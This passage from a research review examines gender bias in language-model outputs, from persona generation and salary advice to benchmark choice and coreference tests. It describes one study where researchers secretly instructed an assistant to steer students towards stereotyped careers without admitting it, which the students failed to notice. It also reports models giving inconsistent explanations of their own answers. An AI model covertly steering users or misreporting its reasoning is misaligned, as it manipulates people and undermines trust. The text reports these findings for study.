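Non-binary people would be missing even from a set that matched the labour statistics perfectly. The official table counts only women and men, so a set of 900 women and 100 men fits it exactly. Comparing the set with the reference share therefore can't reveal that non-binary people are absent, and neither can comparing one job with another, because they are missing from all of them. Research can also leave them out. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) let people label faces in online images as female, male or non-binary, then excluded the 2 percent of judgements that were "non-binary". Those labels recorded how a face looked to a stranger, so they are a poor guide to how many non-binary people the pictures showed.

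Women in jobs held mostly by men, such as the construction workers in the stories described earlier, are in the same position as the male assistants. Chien and Danks discuss a conversation in which ChatGPT, asked for famous soccer stars, named only men. A girl who plays soccer might conclude that recognition and a professional career are out of her reach. In some male-dominated jobs, however, models overrepresent women. Stories in which 99 percent of software engineers are women erase the men, but most readers have plenty of other evidence that men write software. How much harm an erasure does probably depends on what else readers see.

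The women who do hold the job are fully represented, but they risk being stereotyped. If readers come to see being a woman as part of the job, it becomes "women's work". In *When AI Met Gender*, a report from King's College London, Seo and Chung argue that the unequal division of unpaid care devalues such work. An assistant's skill at running an office may then look like a natural inclination to help, which makes it hard to argue for a pay rise. This last step is an inference that none of the experiments below tests. Flattering stereotypes can also hurt. Chien and Danks cite research on "model minorities", whose members may suffer stress and low self-esteem because of the good qualities that others expect of them.

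### Experiments with pictures

In 2015, Kay, Matuszek and Munson published an early test using image search results that showed different proportions of men and women in a job. According to *Representativeness and face-ism*, a later article on gender bias in image search, such results can shift people's perception of an occupation's gender mix by about 7 percent.

People already have ideas about most jobs, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of pictures. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) therefore chose four jobs that most Americans have never heard of: chandler, draper, peruker (wigmaker) and lapidary. They showed 130 US participants sets of pictures for each job. Some sets had nine men for every woman, and others had equal numbers of each. They randomly assigned which jobs each participant saw in which version,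 and participants gave their first impressions of each job before seeing any pictures.

The World Economic Forum (2022) reported that after people saw the balanced sets of pictures, they gave more equal estimates of how likely men and women were to be hired, and were more likely to choose a woman for the job themselves. The pictures therefore affected people's choices as well as their beliefs, though the choice was hypothetical and the trade was obscure. Pictures probably have less influence on familiar jobs such as administrative assistant.

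The unequal sets had the same 90 percent majority as the administrative assistants, with the genders reversed. The experiment compared that majority with an even split, so it didn't test the step from 90 percent to 100, where the minority is erased. If the result carries over to administrative assistants, profiles that matched the workforce exactly could still lead people to prefer women for the job.

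Guilbeault and colleagues ran a larger experiment on more familiar jobs that also covered text. They recruited a nationally representative US sample, and 423 people completed the task. In two groups, each person used Google to look up 22 occupations, chosen at random from 54 in science, technology and the arts. One group searched for images and the other for written descriptions in Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male.

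The image group's gender associations were stronger than the control group's by 0.06 on average, whichever gender they favoured. If we treat the scale as running from all women to all men, 0.06 is a difference of 3 percentage points. Some jobs showed much larger differences between groups. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

The text group's associations did not differ significantly from the control group's, but this doesn't show that text is harmless. A news article can describe an occupation without mentioning anyone's gender, while a photograph of a worker nearly always suggests one, and the images people found were much more gendered than the texts. A model's personas come with a name, a pronoun and often a gender field, so in this respect they are closer to photographs than to news articles. When Guilbeault and colleagues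 looked only at people who had uploaded gendered material, the average association was still stronger for images (0.41) than for text (0.35), but this comparison doesn't show whether gendered text had any effect of its own.

The participants also took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how readily someone links men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed a stronger link than the control group, and three days later it was the only group that did. But right after the searches, it did not differ significantly from the text group. The researchers call these results suggestive because psychologists dispute how reliable the test is.

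A later study, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), found that women look younger than men in online pictures across occupations, although the US workforce has no systematic age gap of this kind. In an experiment with 459 people, googling images of occupations strengthened this bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences.

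### Experiments with model-written text

Few experiments have tested text from a language model, and the two described here measured what people wrote with a model's help. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, asked 414 people to write short stories in English. Some wrote unaided, and others saw up to three suggestions for the next word, as on a phone keyboard. The suggestions came from a model that either followed stereotypes or went against them, for instance by favouring "she" in a story about a doctor.

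Suggestions that went against a stereotype sometimes led people to write more stories that did the same, but those stories did not outnumber the stereotypical ones in any scenario. Writers also overrode these suggestions much more often than stereotypical ones. A real product is unlikely to go against stereotypes in every suggestion, so Baumler and Daumé treat their result as an upper limit on what correcting the suggestions could achieve.

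The result also suggests that a model is only one source of the stereotypes in what people write with it. An author writing a story with an administrative assistant in it may well make the character a woman without a model's help. Measuring what the model adds to that habit requires a comparison group that writes without the model.

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, found a larger effect with an assistant they had deliberately biased. They gave 123 undergraduates a short biography of a fictional student and asked for a career plan of at least 200 words. Each biography had two versions, differing only in name and pronouns. Some undergraduates wrote alone. Others used Llama 3.3 70B with a hidden instruction either to base its career suggestions on the person's experience and skills or to steer men and women towards stereotyped jobs without admitting it.

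The researchers counted a job as stereotyped if more than 60 percent of US workers in it shared the fictional student's gender, so administrative assistant would count for a woman. They had also asked the assistant to write career plans by itself, which allows a comparison.

| Writing help | Students' plans with a stereotyped job | Assistant's own plans with one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | not applicable |
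| Neutral assistant | 39% | 35% |
| Biased assistant | 71% | 74% |

The students who used the biased assistant stereotyped almost as often as the assistant did by itself. None of them reported noticing anything unusual, and they rated its influence on their recommendations slightly lower than the neutral group did. The difference between the neutral assistant and no assistant was small enough to be due to chance.

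The bias mostly affected the plans for women. Hossain and colleagues used a classifier to count the sentences that described someone as independent, ambitious or successful. In plans for women, the share of such sentences was 48 percent with the biased assistant, 64 percent with the neutral one and 63 percent with no assistant. In plans for men, the differences were not significant.

Students who used the neutral assistant still favored jobs held mostly by men, recommending them to about 60 percent of the women and 62 percent of the men. These similar rates keep the stereotyping score low, but the students steered most people of both genders away from jobs like administrative assistant.

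This experiment shows that a biased assistant can affect what people write, and that they may not notice. It doesn't measure how often ordinary assistants do this, because the bias came from an explicit instruction. We also don't know whether the students changed their minds or just accepted a convenient suggestion, since nobody tested them again without the assistant. Neither of these experiments directly tested the administrative assistant example. A direct test would show some readers personas who are all women and other readers a set that is 90 percent women, then ask both groups who does the job.

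### Résumés for people who don't exist

A model's portrayal of workers could also do harm without persuading any reader, if it affects the documents the model writes and the decisions it helps to make. Guilbeault and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT write résumés for 54 occupations under typical male and female names. Stanford University reported more than 34,500 résumés in *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, while Nature Asia reported 40,000 in a press release.

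ChatGPT made the women in these résumés 1.6 years younger than the men on average, according to Nature Asia, and gave them less experience, according to Stanford University. When the researchers then asked it to rate the résumés, it gave the highest ratings to older men.

The names indicated each worker's gender to ChatGPT, so this isn't a case of erasure. But it shows why counting women and men isn't enough. Even if a developer corrected a model until half of its construction managers were women, it might still portray those women as the junior managers.

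An average gap of 1.6 years is modest, and real applicants usually supply their own dates and job histories, so a model has less to invent. The risk is greater when someone gives a chatbot a name and a job title and asks it to fill in the rest. Stanford University suggests that tools employers use to review résumés may favour older men over older women and younger applicants. Delecourt told Walsh in an article for the University of California that such distortions "could be widening gaps in the labor market". Both are predictions, since ChatGPT produced the ratings and no employer acted on them.

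### Advice on pay and careers

A model's assumptions can affect someone's income more directly through the advice it gives. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked models to help job candidates prepare for negotiations. The candidates were identical except for gender, and none mentioned children, family or what they wanted from the job.

Their first study used 6,000 open-ended requests from candidates who stated their gender and were applying to be marketing managers, IT managers or management consultants. The recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men on average. In the second study, only first names and pronouns indicated gender. The researchers sent 20,000 requests to each of four models, and all four recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594.

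The average gap over the four models was $5,820, but only about $2,450 without Claude. Born and colleagues therefore put more weight on the gap's consistent direction than on its average size. Across models, the gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations of the recommendations. A single user could never detect a difference of that size, because one woman's recommendation can easily be higher than one man's.

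The models also told female and male candidates to ask for different things. In the open-ended study, 80 percent of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89 percent of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. In the second study, each model ranked 25 possible demands by importance. Remote work and parental leave ranked higher for women, while company shares and help with relocation ranked higher for men. The difference was significant for every demand except wellness programmes.

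Born and colleagues had 500 US adults rate how strongly each demand was associated with being a breadwinner or a caregiver. The models' rankings followed these ratings closely, with a correlation of magnitude 0.71 between a demand's link to caregiving and its priority for women. The models applied a familiar division between breadwinners and caregivers to people who had not described their own roles.

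Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has revealed no preference is what economists call statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. This is their reply to the defense that women, on average, value flexible work more, so the models' advice is a reasonable guess. That defense uses the same reasoning that makes "woman" the best single guess for an administrative assistant. They add that preferences partly reflect the choices people face. In earlier research they cite, women and men differed less in their wish for family-friendly terms once the long-term cost in pay was clear to them.

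The defence is also weaker for salary than for working hours. A woman may want to work from home more than a man does, but she has no obvious reason to want lower pay for the same job. A model might be predicting what women usually ask for or what employers usually pay them, and either prediction would carry an existing pay gap into the next negotiation.

It is not known whether users act on the advice. Born and colleagues studied only the models' answers, though they cite decades of research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation affect its outcome. Some evidence also suggests that people like stereotyped advice. Baumler and Daumé describe experiments by Krause and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues in which participants preferred gender-biased suggestions of careers and university subjects to corrected ones. If the people who rate a model's replies share this preference,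 preference training could reward such advice. Born and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the models tailor their advice to what each gender is expected to approve of, but their study design can't confirm it.

Other tests point the same way with less precision. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) compared the salaries that several models suggested for personas who differed in gender, ethnicity and other traits, and found significant differences in more than 27 percent of the pairs. At the usual significance threshold, chance would produce about 5 percent. Press coverage focused on one example, described by The Next Web (2025), in which OpenAI's o3 suggested that a woman ask for $280,000 and an otherwise identical man ask for $400,000. That gap comes from one pair of answers and is about 20 times the average gap that Born and colleagues found.

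Plan International, a children's rights organisation, tested ChatGPT 5.3 in October 2026 with questions from users who identified as girls or boys. According to Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026), a Finnish news report, ChatGPT suggested nursing or childcare to girls and careers such as doctor or firefighter to boys, and it encouraged boys to ask for higher pay. Qué!'s *Detectan sexismo en ChatGPT con consejos laborales y salariales distintos* (2026) reported the same findings in Spain. These examples come without rates, so they don't show how often a girl would get such an answer. *Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) compared rates and found that ChatGPT's ratio of science and technology suggestions to other paths differed widely between prompts for 10- to 16-year-olds that used typical girls' names and those that used typical boys' names.

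When a model suggests careers, it picks a job for a given gender, whereas in the administrative assistant example it picks a gender for a given job. A model could stereotype in one task and not the other, so generating 1,000 female assistants doesn't prove that the same model would steer girls towards office work.

### Strong associations, equal results

*Bias Transmission in Large Language Models* (Morehouse, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 strongly associated jobs with genders, linking surgeons with men and nurses with women, much as people do. But the cover letters it wrote for women were as strong as those it wrote for men. It also evaluated information equally whether a man or a woman had written it, which people did not.

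*Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* similarly found no significant gender difference in length or broad measures of language in letters for applicants to train as orthopaedic surgeons, though there were some subtle differences in wording. Orthopaedic surgery is a demanding test because GPT-4 associated "surgeon" with men.

These results show that a model with stereotyped associations can still treat people equally in some tasks. They don't refute the salary findings, which concern newer models and a different task. Equal cover letters from GPT-4 are weak evidence about the salaries Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommends.

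The difference may depend on how much missing information the model has to fill in. A good cover letter has much the same qualities whoever signs it, and an applicant's record can supply most of the content. There is no single right salary target, and Born and colleagues deliberately gave little information about the candidates in their first study, which left room for assumptions based on gender. ChatGPT also had to fill in ages and careers for its résumés. If this explanation is right, the pay gap should shrink as users say more about their experience and what they want, and a woman who types only her name and job title would get the most stereotyped advice.

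## Choosing what to compare the model with

Suppose a model writes 1,000 profiles of administrative assistants, 700 of women and 300 of men. That is 200 women too few if the profiles should match the workforce, which is 90% women, but 200 too many if they should be split equally between women and men. An auditor needs to choose a standard before calling the result biased.

Whether a model generates too many women depends on what it is compared with. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six models to create a CEO in the United States, 30 times each. Women made up 77 to 100 percent of the characters, depending on the model. Women are 33 percent of US chief executives, so by that standard every model produced too many, by 44 to 67 percentage points. Compared with the US population, which is 49.8 percent women, the excess is 27 to 50 points. Someone who wants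 fiction to challenge the image of the male boss may see nothing wrong with these results, while someone who thinks a model shouldn't assume a gender would object to them as much as to a set of men.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish a reference, which records the make-up of a population, from a target, which is the make-up that the outputs ought to have. Even if a reference is accurate, an auditor still has to argue that it should be the target. Outputs that miss the target aren't automatically unfair, so an auditor who calls them unfair has to make a further argument about who is wronged.

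Auditors can choose among four main standards for gender and jobs: the workforce, equal numbers of men and women, what people believe about the job, and no gender at all.

### Matching the workforce

The case for matching the workforce is strongest when the output stands in for real workers. If a company uses a model to generate 1,000 fictional administrative assistants and predict how its actual assistants will react to a new policy, a set without men is wrong in the same way as a bad survey sample. Workforce figures are also public, so anyone can check the comparison, and matching them keeps a minority in the output at its true share.

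The main objection is that this standard makes today's workforce the pattern for the people a model invents. Zheng and colleagues point out that the make-up of a job results from education, barriers to entry and promotion, personnel practices and discrimination. The final percentage isn't enough to determine how much each of these contributed, or which are worth reproducing. If employers turned away men who applied for office jobs, fewer men would appear in the statistics, and a model that matched those statistics would repeat the imbalance.

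Van der Linden and colleagues compared all their results with labour statistics, but treat these as "a descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal". They warn that an accurate portrayal can make an inequality look natural. They also note that a difference from the statistics may be welcome, as when a model shows a higher share of women in a prestigious profession than the statistics do.

This objection limits where the standard applies more than it refutes the standard. Zheng and colleagues accept workforce shares when someone has stated a purpose that calls for them, such as simulating a workforce or reconstructing a historical one. They add that reproducing the shares in these cases doesn't necessarily mean endorsing what caused them.

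### Showing equal numbers

Running an office doesn't require a woman, so men and women should arguably appear equally often when a model invents an assistant. A target of 500 women and 500 men also needs no labour statistics and never goes out of date.

Zheng and colleagues reach almost the same numbers with a more careful argument. A prompt about "a CEO in the United States" names a place, and they argue that a general portrayal of a place should be judged by how it includes the residents. If there is no reason to give some residents more weight than others, each counts equally. Women should then be 49.8 percent of the characters in every role, whether CEO or administrative assistant. The researchers present this as a premise that others can dispute and limit it to general portrayals.

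An equal split can hide who does the work. A reader who read about 500 male and 500 female assistants would not learn that women hold nine in ten of these jobs, or that low pay in the job mostly affects women. Van der Linden and colleagues similarly write that "surface fairness" can obscure deeper disparities. Imposing balance can also falsify history, as when Google's Gemini image generator drew people of color as Nazi soldiers.

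An equal split also depends on how many categories the auditor lists. Two genders get 500 of the 1,000 profiles each, but if the auditor adds a third category for non-binary people, each group gets about 333, far above the share of non-binary people in any population. Using population shares avoids this problem, but only where data on the group's size exist.

For gender in the United States, equal categories and population shares differ by only 0.2 points, but the choice between them can matter a great deal for other traits. Zheng and colleagues collected 51,840 characters in six roles and 12 places, some from prompts that also asked for race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the models' distance from the population targets ranged from 0.508 to 0.606. When the researchers replaced those targets with equal categories, using the same outputs, the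 distances for individual combinations of place and role changed by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model.

### Matching what people believe

A model that reproduces popular beliefs about a job is useful to a researcher who studies stereotypes, or to a novelist who wants to know what readers will assume. Simulated survey respondents should give the answers real people give, including the mistaken ones. Comparing a model's output with popular beliefs can also help explain a skew. If the output differs from the workforce but matches what people believe, the model may have learned the difference from how people write about the job.

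If fairness is judged against what people believe, however, a model can pass by reproducing a stereotype. If everyone believed that all administrative assistants were women, a model that made all 1,000 of its assistants women would pass, and one that matched the actual workforce would fail.

Beliefs are also an unstable benchmark. In the experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, the average ratings for people who model for a living correspond to 66 percent women after text searches and 81 percent after image searches, if the scale runs evenly from all women to all men. An auditor using these ratings as a target would have to choose between figures 15 points apart.

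Some researchers measure the association with pictures instead. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) describes a score that runs from −1, when all the faces in online images of an occupation are female, to 1, when all are male. The score measures how the internet portrays a job, which may differ from what people believe and from who does the work.

The same paper also has a simpler test, which counts an image as "stereotype-congruent" if it shows the gender that holds most of the jobs in the official figures. By this rule, all 1,000 female assistants are congruent. But 900 would be congruent even in a set that matched the workforce exactly, so a high count doesn't by itself show that a model's output is more skewed than the workforce.

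### Assuming no gender

A request for an administrative assistant contains no information about gender, so a model can answer without adding any. Neutral wording can't misgender anyone, and it doesn't exclude non-binary people, as a choice between "he" and "she" does.

But some tasks need a gender, and readers may assume one even when the text is neutral. Someone who associates office work with women can read about an assistant called "they" and still picture a woman, so the neutral text does nothing to make the men in the job visible.

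This standard also requires the auditor to report both how often the model states a gender and the gender split among those outputs. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 profiles state no gender and the other 50 describe women. The model is neutral in 95 percent of profiles, but women make up 100 percent of those that state a gender. Zheng and colleagues therefore report the number of outputs they could classify and, separately, the gender split among them.

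### Letting the purpose decide

In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues that the value of variety in a model's output depends on the purpose of the task. A factual question should get the same correct answer every time, so variety is a sign of error. In creative work, users want variety, and repetition is a failure. When the aim is to represent people fairly, sameness amounts to erasure or stereotyping. When the aim is safety, sameness is good, because a model should follow its rules however someone phrases the request.

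Whether a model should give the same answer every time therefore depends on the task. If a thousand people ask what share of administrative assistants are women, they should all get the same figure, but if each asks the model to invent an assistant, the answers should differ.

Dhingra's framework shows whether a task calls for more variety or less, but not how much, and it doesn't settle conflicts between purposes. A set of 500 women and 500 men is more varied than a set of 900 women and 100 men, but it matches the workforce less closely. An auditor still has to take a number from one of the four standards.

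The table applies each standard to three tasks. The row for beliefs assumes, for illustration, that people think 95 percent of administrative assistants are women.

| Standard | 1,000 personas for a simulation | One character in a story | Letter to a real assistant of unknown gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 900 women, 100 men | Either gender, with a woman in nine of ten stories | "Ms", which is wrong for one recipient in ten |
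| Equal numbers | 500 women, 500 men | Either gender, with even odds | "Ms" or "Mr" at random, which is wrong half the time |
| Beliefs | 950 women, 50 men | The gender most readers expect, in 95 of 100 stories | "Ms", which is wrong for one recipient in ten |
| No gender | Gender left blank | No gendered words | Neutral wording or a question |

If the simulation's personas stand in for the current workforce, 900 women and 100 men is the natural choice. One good reason to generate 500 of each instead is to compare how men and women answer a yes-or-no question, because 100 men give a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, while 500 give up to about 4. Survey researchers often include extra people from a small group for this reason, then weight the results to match the true shares. The same method works here if the invented men answer as real men would, which is a large assumption.

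Like Linda's profile, a single character in a story is not an error, as Zheng and colleagues also argue. The standard therefore applies only to the stories a model writes for many users, taken together. For general fiction, an even split is a reasonable standard, since few people read novels to learn the make-up of the workforce. Historical workforce figures are better suited to a realistic drama about a typing pool in 1960. An author who cares about the character's gender can state it.

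The letter, like the farewell card, goes to a real person, and a model that guesses the person's gender could misgender them. The model can avoid guessing by writing "Dear Alex Morgan" or by asking the user which title to use. These are the only safe choices, and a model should always use one of them, even if it varies the gender of the characters it invents.

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built this kind of choice into a tool for image generators. The user can choose an even split, shares taken from statistics, or their own proportions. A language model looks up the statistics and returns them with its sources and level of confidence. If it finds nothing reliable, the tool uses an even split unless the user has set something else. Nizam and Davis don't claim to know the correct target, and they accept that a user could choose a biased one. But declaring the target lets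 others dispute it and check how closely the images follow it.

However, most people who ask a chatbot for a profile will never specify a target, so they will get the model's default. Developers therefore can't leave the decision entirely to users.

### One model, opposite targets

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single model could follow either of two standards. The researchers tested models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one in which a nurse tells a patient that "_ shift would be ending in an hour". The sentences covered 60 occupations, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to "her", "his" and "their".

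They then calculated the correlation between the probability of a female pronoun and the share of women in each job. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. When the models were given no further instructions, the correlation was about 0.6 for every model size.

When the researchers told the largest model to avoid gender stereotypes and had it think about how to do so, the correlation fell to about 0. The model mostly chose "their", although nobody had told it to use neutral pronouns, and it divided the remaining probability roughly equally between "his" and "her". In another condition, they gave it the labour statistics. For the nurse, they asked for a 90 percent chance of female pronouns and a 10 percent chance of male ones. The correlation rose to nearly 1.

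The correlation alone doesn't prove that the model met either standard. It would also be 1 if the model gave women exactly half their real share in every job, and it could be close to 0 if the model wrote "her" almost everywhere. Ganguli and colleagues therefore checked the probabilities themselves and confirmed that the model was mostly neutral in one condition and close to the workforce shares in the other.

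They took no position on which result was better, because they thought it depended on the context. Their experiment makes it hard to defend a skewed output as simply what the model has learned. The same model could produce neutral pronouns or pronouns that match workforce shares, so someone has to decide which it should do.

The model that closely matched the workforce had only 50 steps of training on human feedback. With more steps, the models tended to put all the probability on either female or male pronouns. This may help explain why, in later tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split but not sample from it.

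Researchers have since disagreed about what the models were doing. Ganguli and colleagues found that models could correct themselves in this way once they had about 22 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold, as its title indicates. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models aren't morally sensitive and don't use outside feedback effectively. Whatever the models understand, the person who wrote the instruction set the target.

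### Finding the official figure

An auditor who chooses the workforce standard still has to decide which figure is right. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* uses the general row for administrative assistants in the BLS table, where women are 91.9 percent. Adding the executive and medical rows gives 92.5 percent. But a model might treat "administrative assistant" as another name for a general office clerk, and only 80.5 percent of general office clerks are women. In 1,000 profiles, these three figures imply 81, 75 and 195 men. A model that produced 150 men would be showing too many compared with the general row for administrative assistants, but too few compared with the row for clerks.

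Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that models may associate a job title with different work than the official category covers. They doubt that this explains their main results, because the largest gaps appeared in jobs with clear titles, such as housekeeper and security guard.

A vague job title can change which gender is in the majority. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of image generators, estimated that 46 percent of "cleaners" are women by taking a weighted average of janitors (about 29 percent women) and maids (about 89 percent). The same calculation with the 2025 BLS table gives 55 percent, which changes "cleaner" from a job held mostly by men to one held mostly by women. Neither average is close to the figure for janitors or maids, so asking the model about each job separately would be a better test. "Chef" and "cook" should also be tested separately, since women are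 26.4 percent of chefs and head cooks but 43.7 percent of other cooks.

Some jobs have no usable figure because BLS withholds the shares for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, such as legal secretaries. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, this affected three of the 11 occupations that the image generator Midjourney depicted as women. Official categories also disappear over time, so van der Linden and colleagues had to replace several from an earlier audit with current equivalents.

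Published shares are survey estimates, which can also miss the minority in a job. In the 2025 BLS table, women are 100.0 percent of 113,000 skincare specialists and 0.0 percent of 121,000 bricklayers and other masons. Some men surely work in skincare, but the survey found too few to register, so a model that never showed a male skincare specialist would match the official figure.

The country matters because the same job can have a different make-up elsewhere. If a prompt doesn't mention a country, comparing the answers with US figures assumes that the user wanted an American. Van der Linden and colleagues avoided this by adding "in the United States" to every request. Nizam and Davis let the user choose between national and worldwide figures.

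The figures should come from the period in which the output is set, so a story set in 1960 needs figures from around 1960. For present-day workers, a difference of a year or two usually matters little. Women were 23 percent of chefs in the 2023 data that van der Linden and colleagues used and 26.4 percent in 2025, and some of that change may be survey noise. For administrative assistants, the BLS, IWPR and Data USA figures for 2023 and 2025 imply between 68 and 88 men in 1,000, so a set of outputs with no men doesn't match any of the three sources.

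US labour statistics have no figure for non-binary workers to compare a model's outputs with. Van der Linden and colleagues left these workers out for that reason, and stress that the omission does not reflect a view about whose identity matters. An auditor could still require that non-binary people sometimes appear in the outputs, but would have to justify that requirement without a workforce figure.

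The table also lists gender and race separately, so it can't show how they combine. Black workers are 8.4 percent of administrative assistants in the general row. A model that described 1,000 assistants could match both columns with 919 women and 81 men, 84 Black assistants in total, and no Black men.

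## Writing the prompts and reading gender from the answers

An auditor who has chosen a reference share needs answers to compare with it. Researchers have collected these with five main kinds of test, but some of the tests cannot show whether male administrative assistants are missing.

| Test | Example prompt | What the auditor records |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun puzzle | "The executive phoned the administrative assistant because she was running late. Who was running late?" | The person the model picks |
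| Sentence completion | "The administrative assistant said that" | The probabilities of "she" and "he" as the next word |
| Structured profile | "Describe an administrative assistant. Give a name, age, gender and hobbies." | The gender field |
| Open story | "Write a short story about an administrative assistant's first week in a new job." | The main character's gender, if the story has one |
| Realistic work task | "Write a sample email from an administrative assistant for our training manual." | The name under the email |

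In a pronoun puzzle, the prompt gives a gender and the model picks the worker. The other four tests use prompts about occupations, so only they can measure how often the model makes the worker a man.

### Pronoun puzzles

These puzzles come from research on coreference resolution, the task of working out whom or what a word refers to. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about 40 jobs. Each sentence mentions two workers and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. One might read, "The manager thanked the administrative assistant because he had found the missing file." People thank someone for finding a file, so "he" must be the assistant. In other sentences grammar alone gives the answer, as in "The manager met the administrative assistant and thanked him", where "him" can't be the manager.

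A system passes WinoBias if it is equally accurate whether or not the pronoun matches the job's majority gender. The three systems Zhao and colleagues tested, which predate today's chatbots, scored an average of 21.1 points lower, out of 100, when the pronoun didn't match. The test treats any majority as a stereotype, however small. In its figures, women are 95 percent of secretaries and 52 percent of editors, and "she" counts as the stereotypical pronoun for both.

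*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), a separate paper with the same main title, introduced Winogender, a set of 720 sentences covering 60 occupations. Each sentence pairs a worker with another person, such as a paramedic with a passenger, and the sentences come in versions with "she", "he" and "they". Ten people answered each one, and 94.9 percent of their answers matched the intended ones. Three automatic systems did worse, and changing "he" to "she" changed their answers for 13 to 68 percent of the sentence pairs, depending on the system.

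In one example from Rudinger and colleagues, women were 38.5 percent of US managers but only about 5 percent of the mentions of managers in a large collection of web news. None of the three systems predicted that a manager was a woman. Rudinger and colleagues point out that such a system has to choose one person or the other, so a difference in percentages can become an all-or-nothing difference in its answers. The same forced choice turns a 90 percent majority among administrative assistants into 100 percent of the answers.

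Winogender also has flaws. In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found that it contains typing errors and sentences that break its own rules, and that it treats different forms of a pronoun as equivalent. Every model they tested did worse on object forms such as "him" than on other forms. If a comparison mixes the forms, a difficulty with grammar can therefore look like gender bias.

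Both 2018 teams warn that a system that fails their test is biased, but that one that passes may be biased too. Failing may also be a poor guide to how a system handles ordinary text. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in a standard collection of news and other writing, their most advanced system's score dropped only from 66.4 to 65.9, although the same system did badly on WinoBias. Ordinary sentences usually contain enough other clues, which the test sentences deliberately leave out.

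The larger problem with the administrative assistant example is that the prompt already contains the pronoun. A model could correctly link "he" to the assistant in every sentence and still make every assistant a woman when asked to invent 1,000 of them.

### The 2023 test of chatbots

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, adapted the puzzles for the new generation of chatbots. They wrote their own sentences because the models had probably been trained on WinoBias, which is freely available on GitHub, and could do well by repeating its answers.

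Kotek and colleagues cite an experiment by Kapoor and Narayanan, who thought it very likely that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trained on the WinoBias test. GPT-3.5 still got 34 percent of the questions wrong when the answer went against a stereotype, compared with 12 percent when it followed one. For GPT-4, the figures were 26 and 8 percent. If the models had trained on the test, that didn't remove the gap, but the true gap may be wider. Kotek and colleagues published only one of the four versions of each of their own sentences, to keep them out of future training data.

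Kotek and colleagues used 15 pairs of jobs, such as doctor and nurse, pilot and flight attendant, and executive and secretary. One sentence reads "The executive told the secretary that she needed to read the memo". Unlike the WinoBias sentences, it has no right answer, because either person might need to read the memo. They wrote four versions of the sentence for each pair, with the jobs in both orders and with both pronouns, making 60 sentences in total.

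The four versions help separate gender from other reasons for an answer. A model might always pick the subject of the sentence, or always pick the person with less power. In either case, changing "she" to "he" would not change the answer. If the answer does change with the pronoun, the model is probably using a link between gender and job.

The researchers gave every sentence to four publicly available models three times, starting a new session each time, which produced 180 answers per model. They did not name the models, saying only that companies had published them in 2023. When the pronoun was "she", the models were on average 6.8 times as likely to choose the stereotypically female job as the male one. When it was "he", they were 3.4 times as likely to choose the stereotypically male job. All four models behaved similarly. The abstract rounds these figures to "3-6 times".

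Only 5 percent of the models' answers mentioned that the sentence was ambiguous. When the researchers then asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person, three of the models answered yes in 64 to 85 percent of cases, and the fourth did in 26 percent. The models could also go against a stereotype when the sentence gave enough information. They matched the pronoun to the right name 97 to 99 percent of the time in sentences such as one about John, the nurse, and Mary, the doctor.

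The models' explanations were unreliable. For a sentence about a teaching assistant and a professor, the answer was the professor when the pronoun was "he" and the teaching assistant when it was "she". Both times, the explanation was that the pronoun refers to the closest noun. That can't be true of both, so an auditor shouldn't rely on a model's own account of why it chose a gender.

Kotek and colleagues also compared the choices with people's ratings of the jobs and with labour statistics. For "he", the choices correlated more strongly with the ratings (0.67) than with the statistics (0.50). For "she", the correlations were 0.49 and 0.46, too close to say much about where the association came from.

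The ratios of 6.8 and 3.4 are harder to interpret than they look, because a model that knew the workforce perfectly would also favour the stereotypical job. Suppose that 90 percent of administrative assistants and a third of executives are women, and that either is equally likely to need the memo. The probability that "she" is the assistant is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.33) = 0.73

This makes the assistant 2.7 times as likely as the executive to be the person meant by "she", and the executive 6.7 times as likely as the assistant to be the person meant by "he". A model that had to give one answer would be right most often if it named the assistant for every "she" and the executive for every "he".

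The best answer to the question is that the sentence is ambiguous, and the clearest fault in the test results is that the models' answers omitted this. The figures are outdated because they describe models from early 2023, and the study covered only 15 pairs of jobs and two genders, all in English.

### Prompts that leave the gender open

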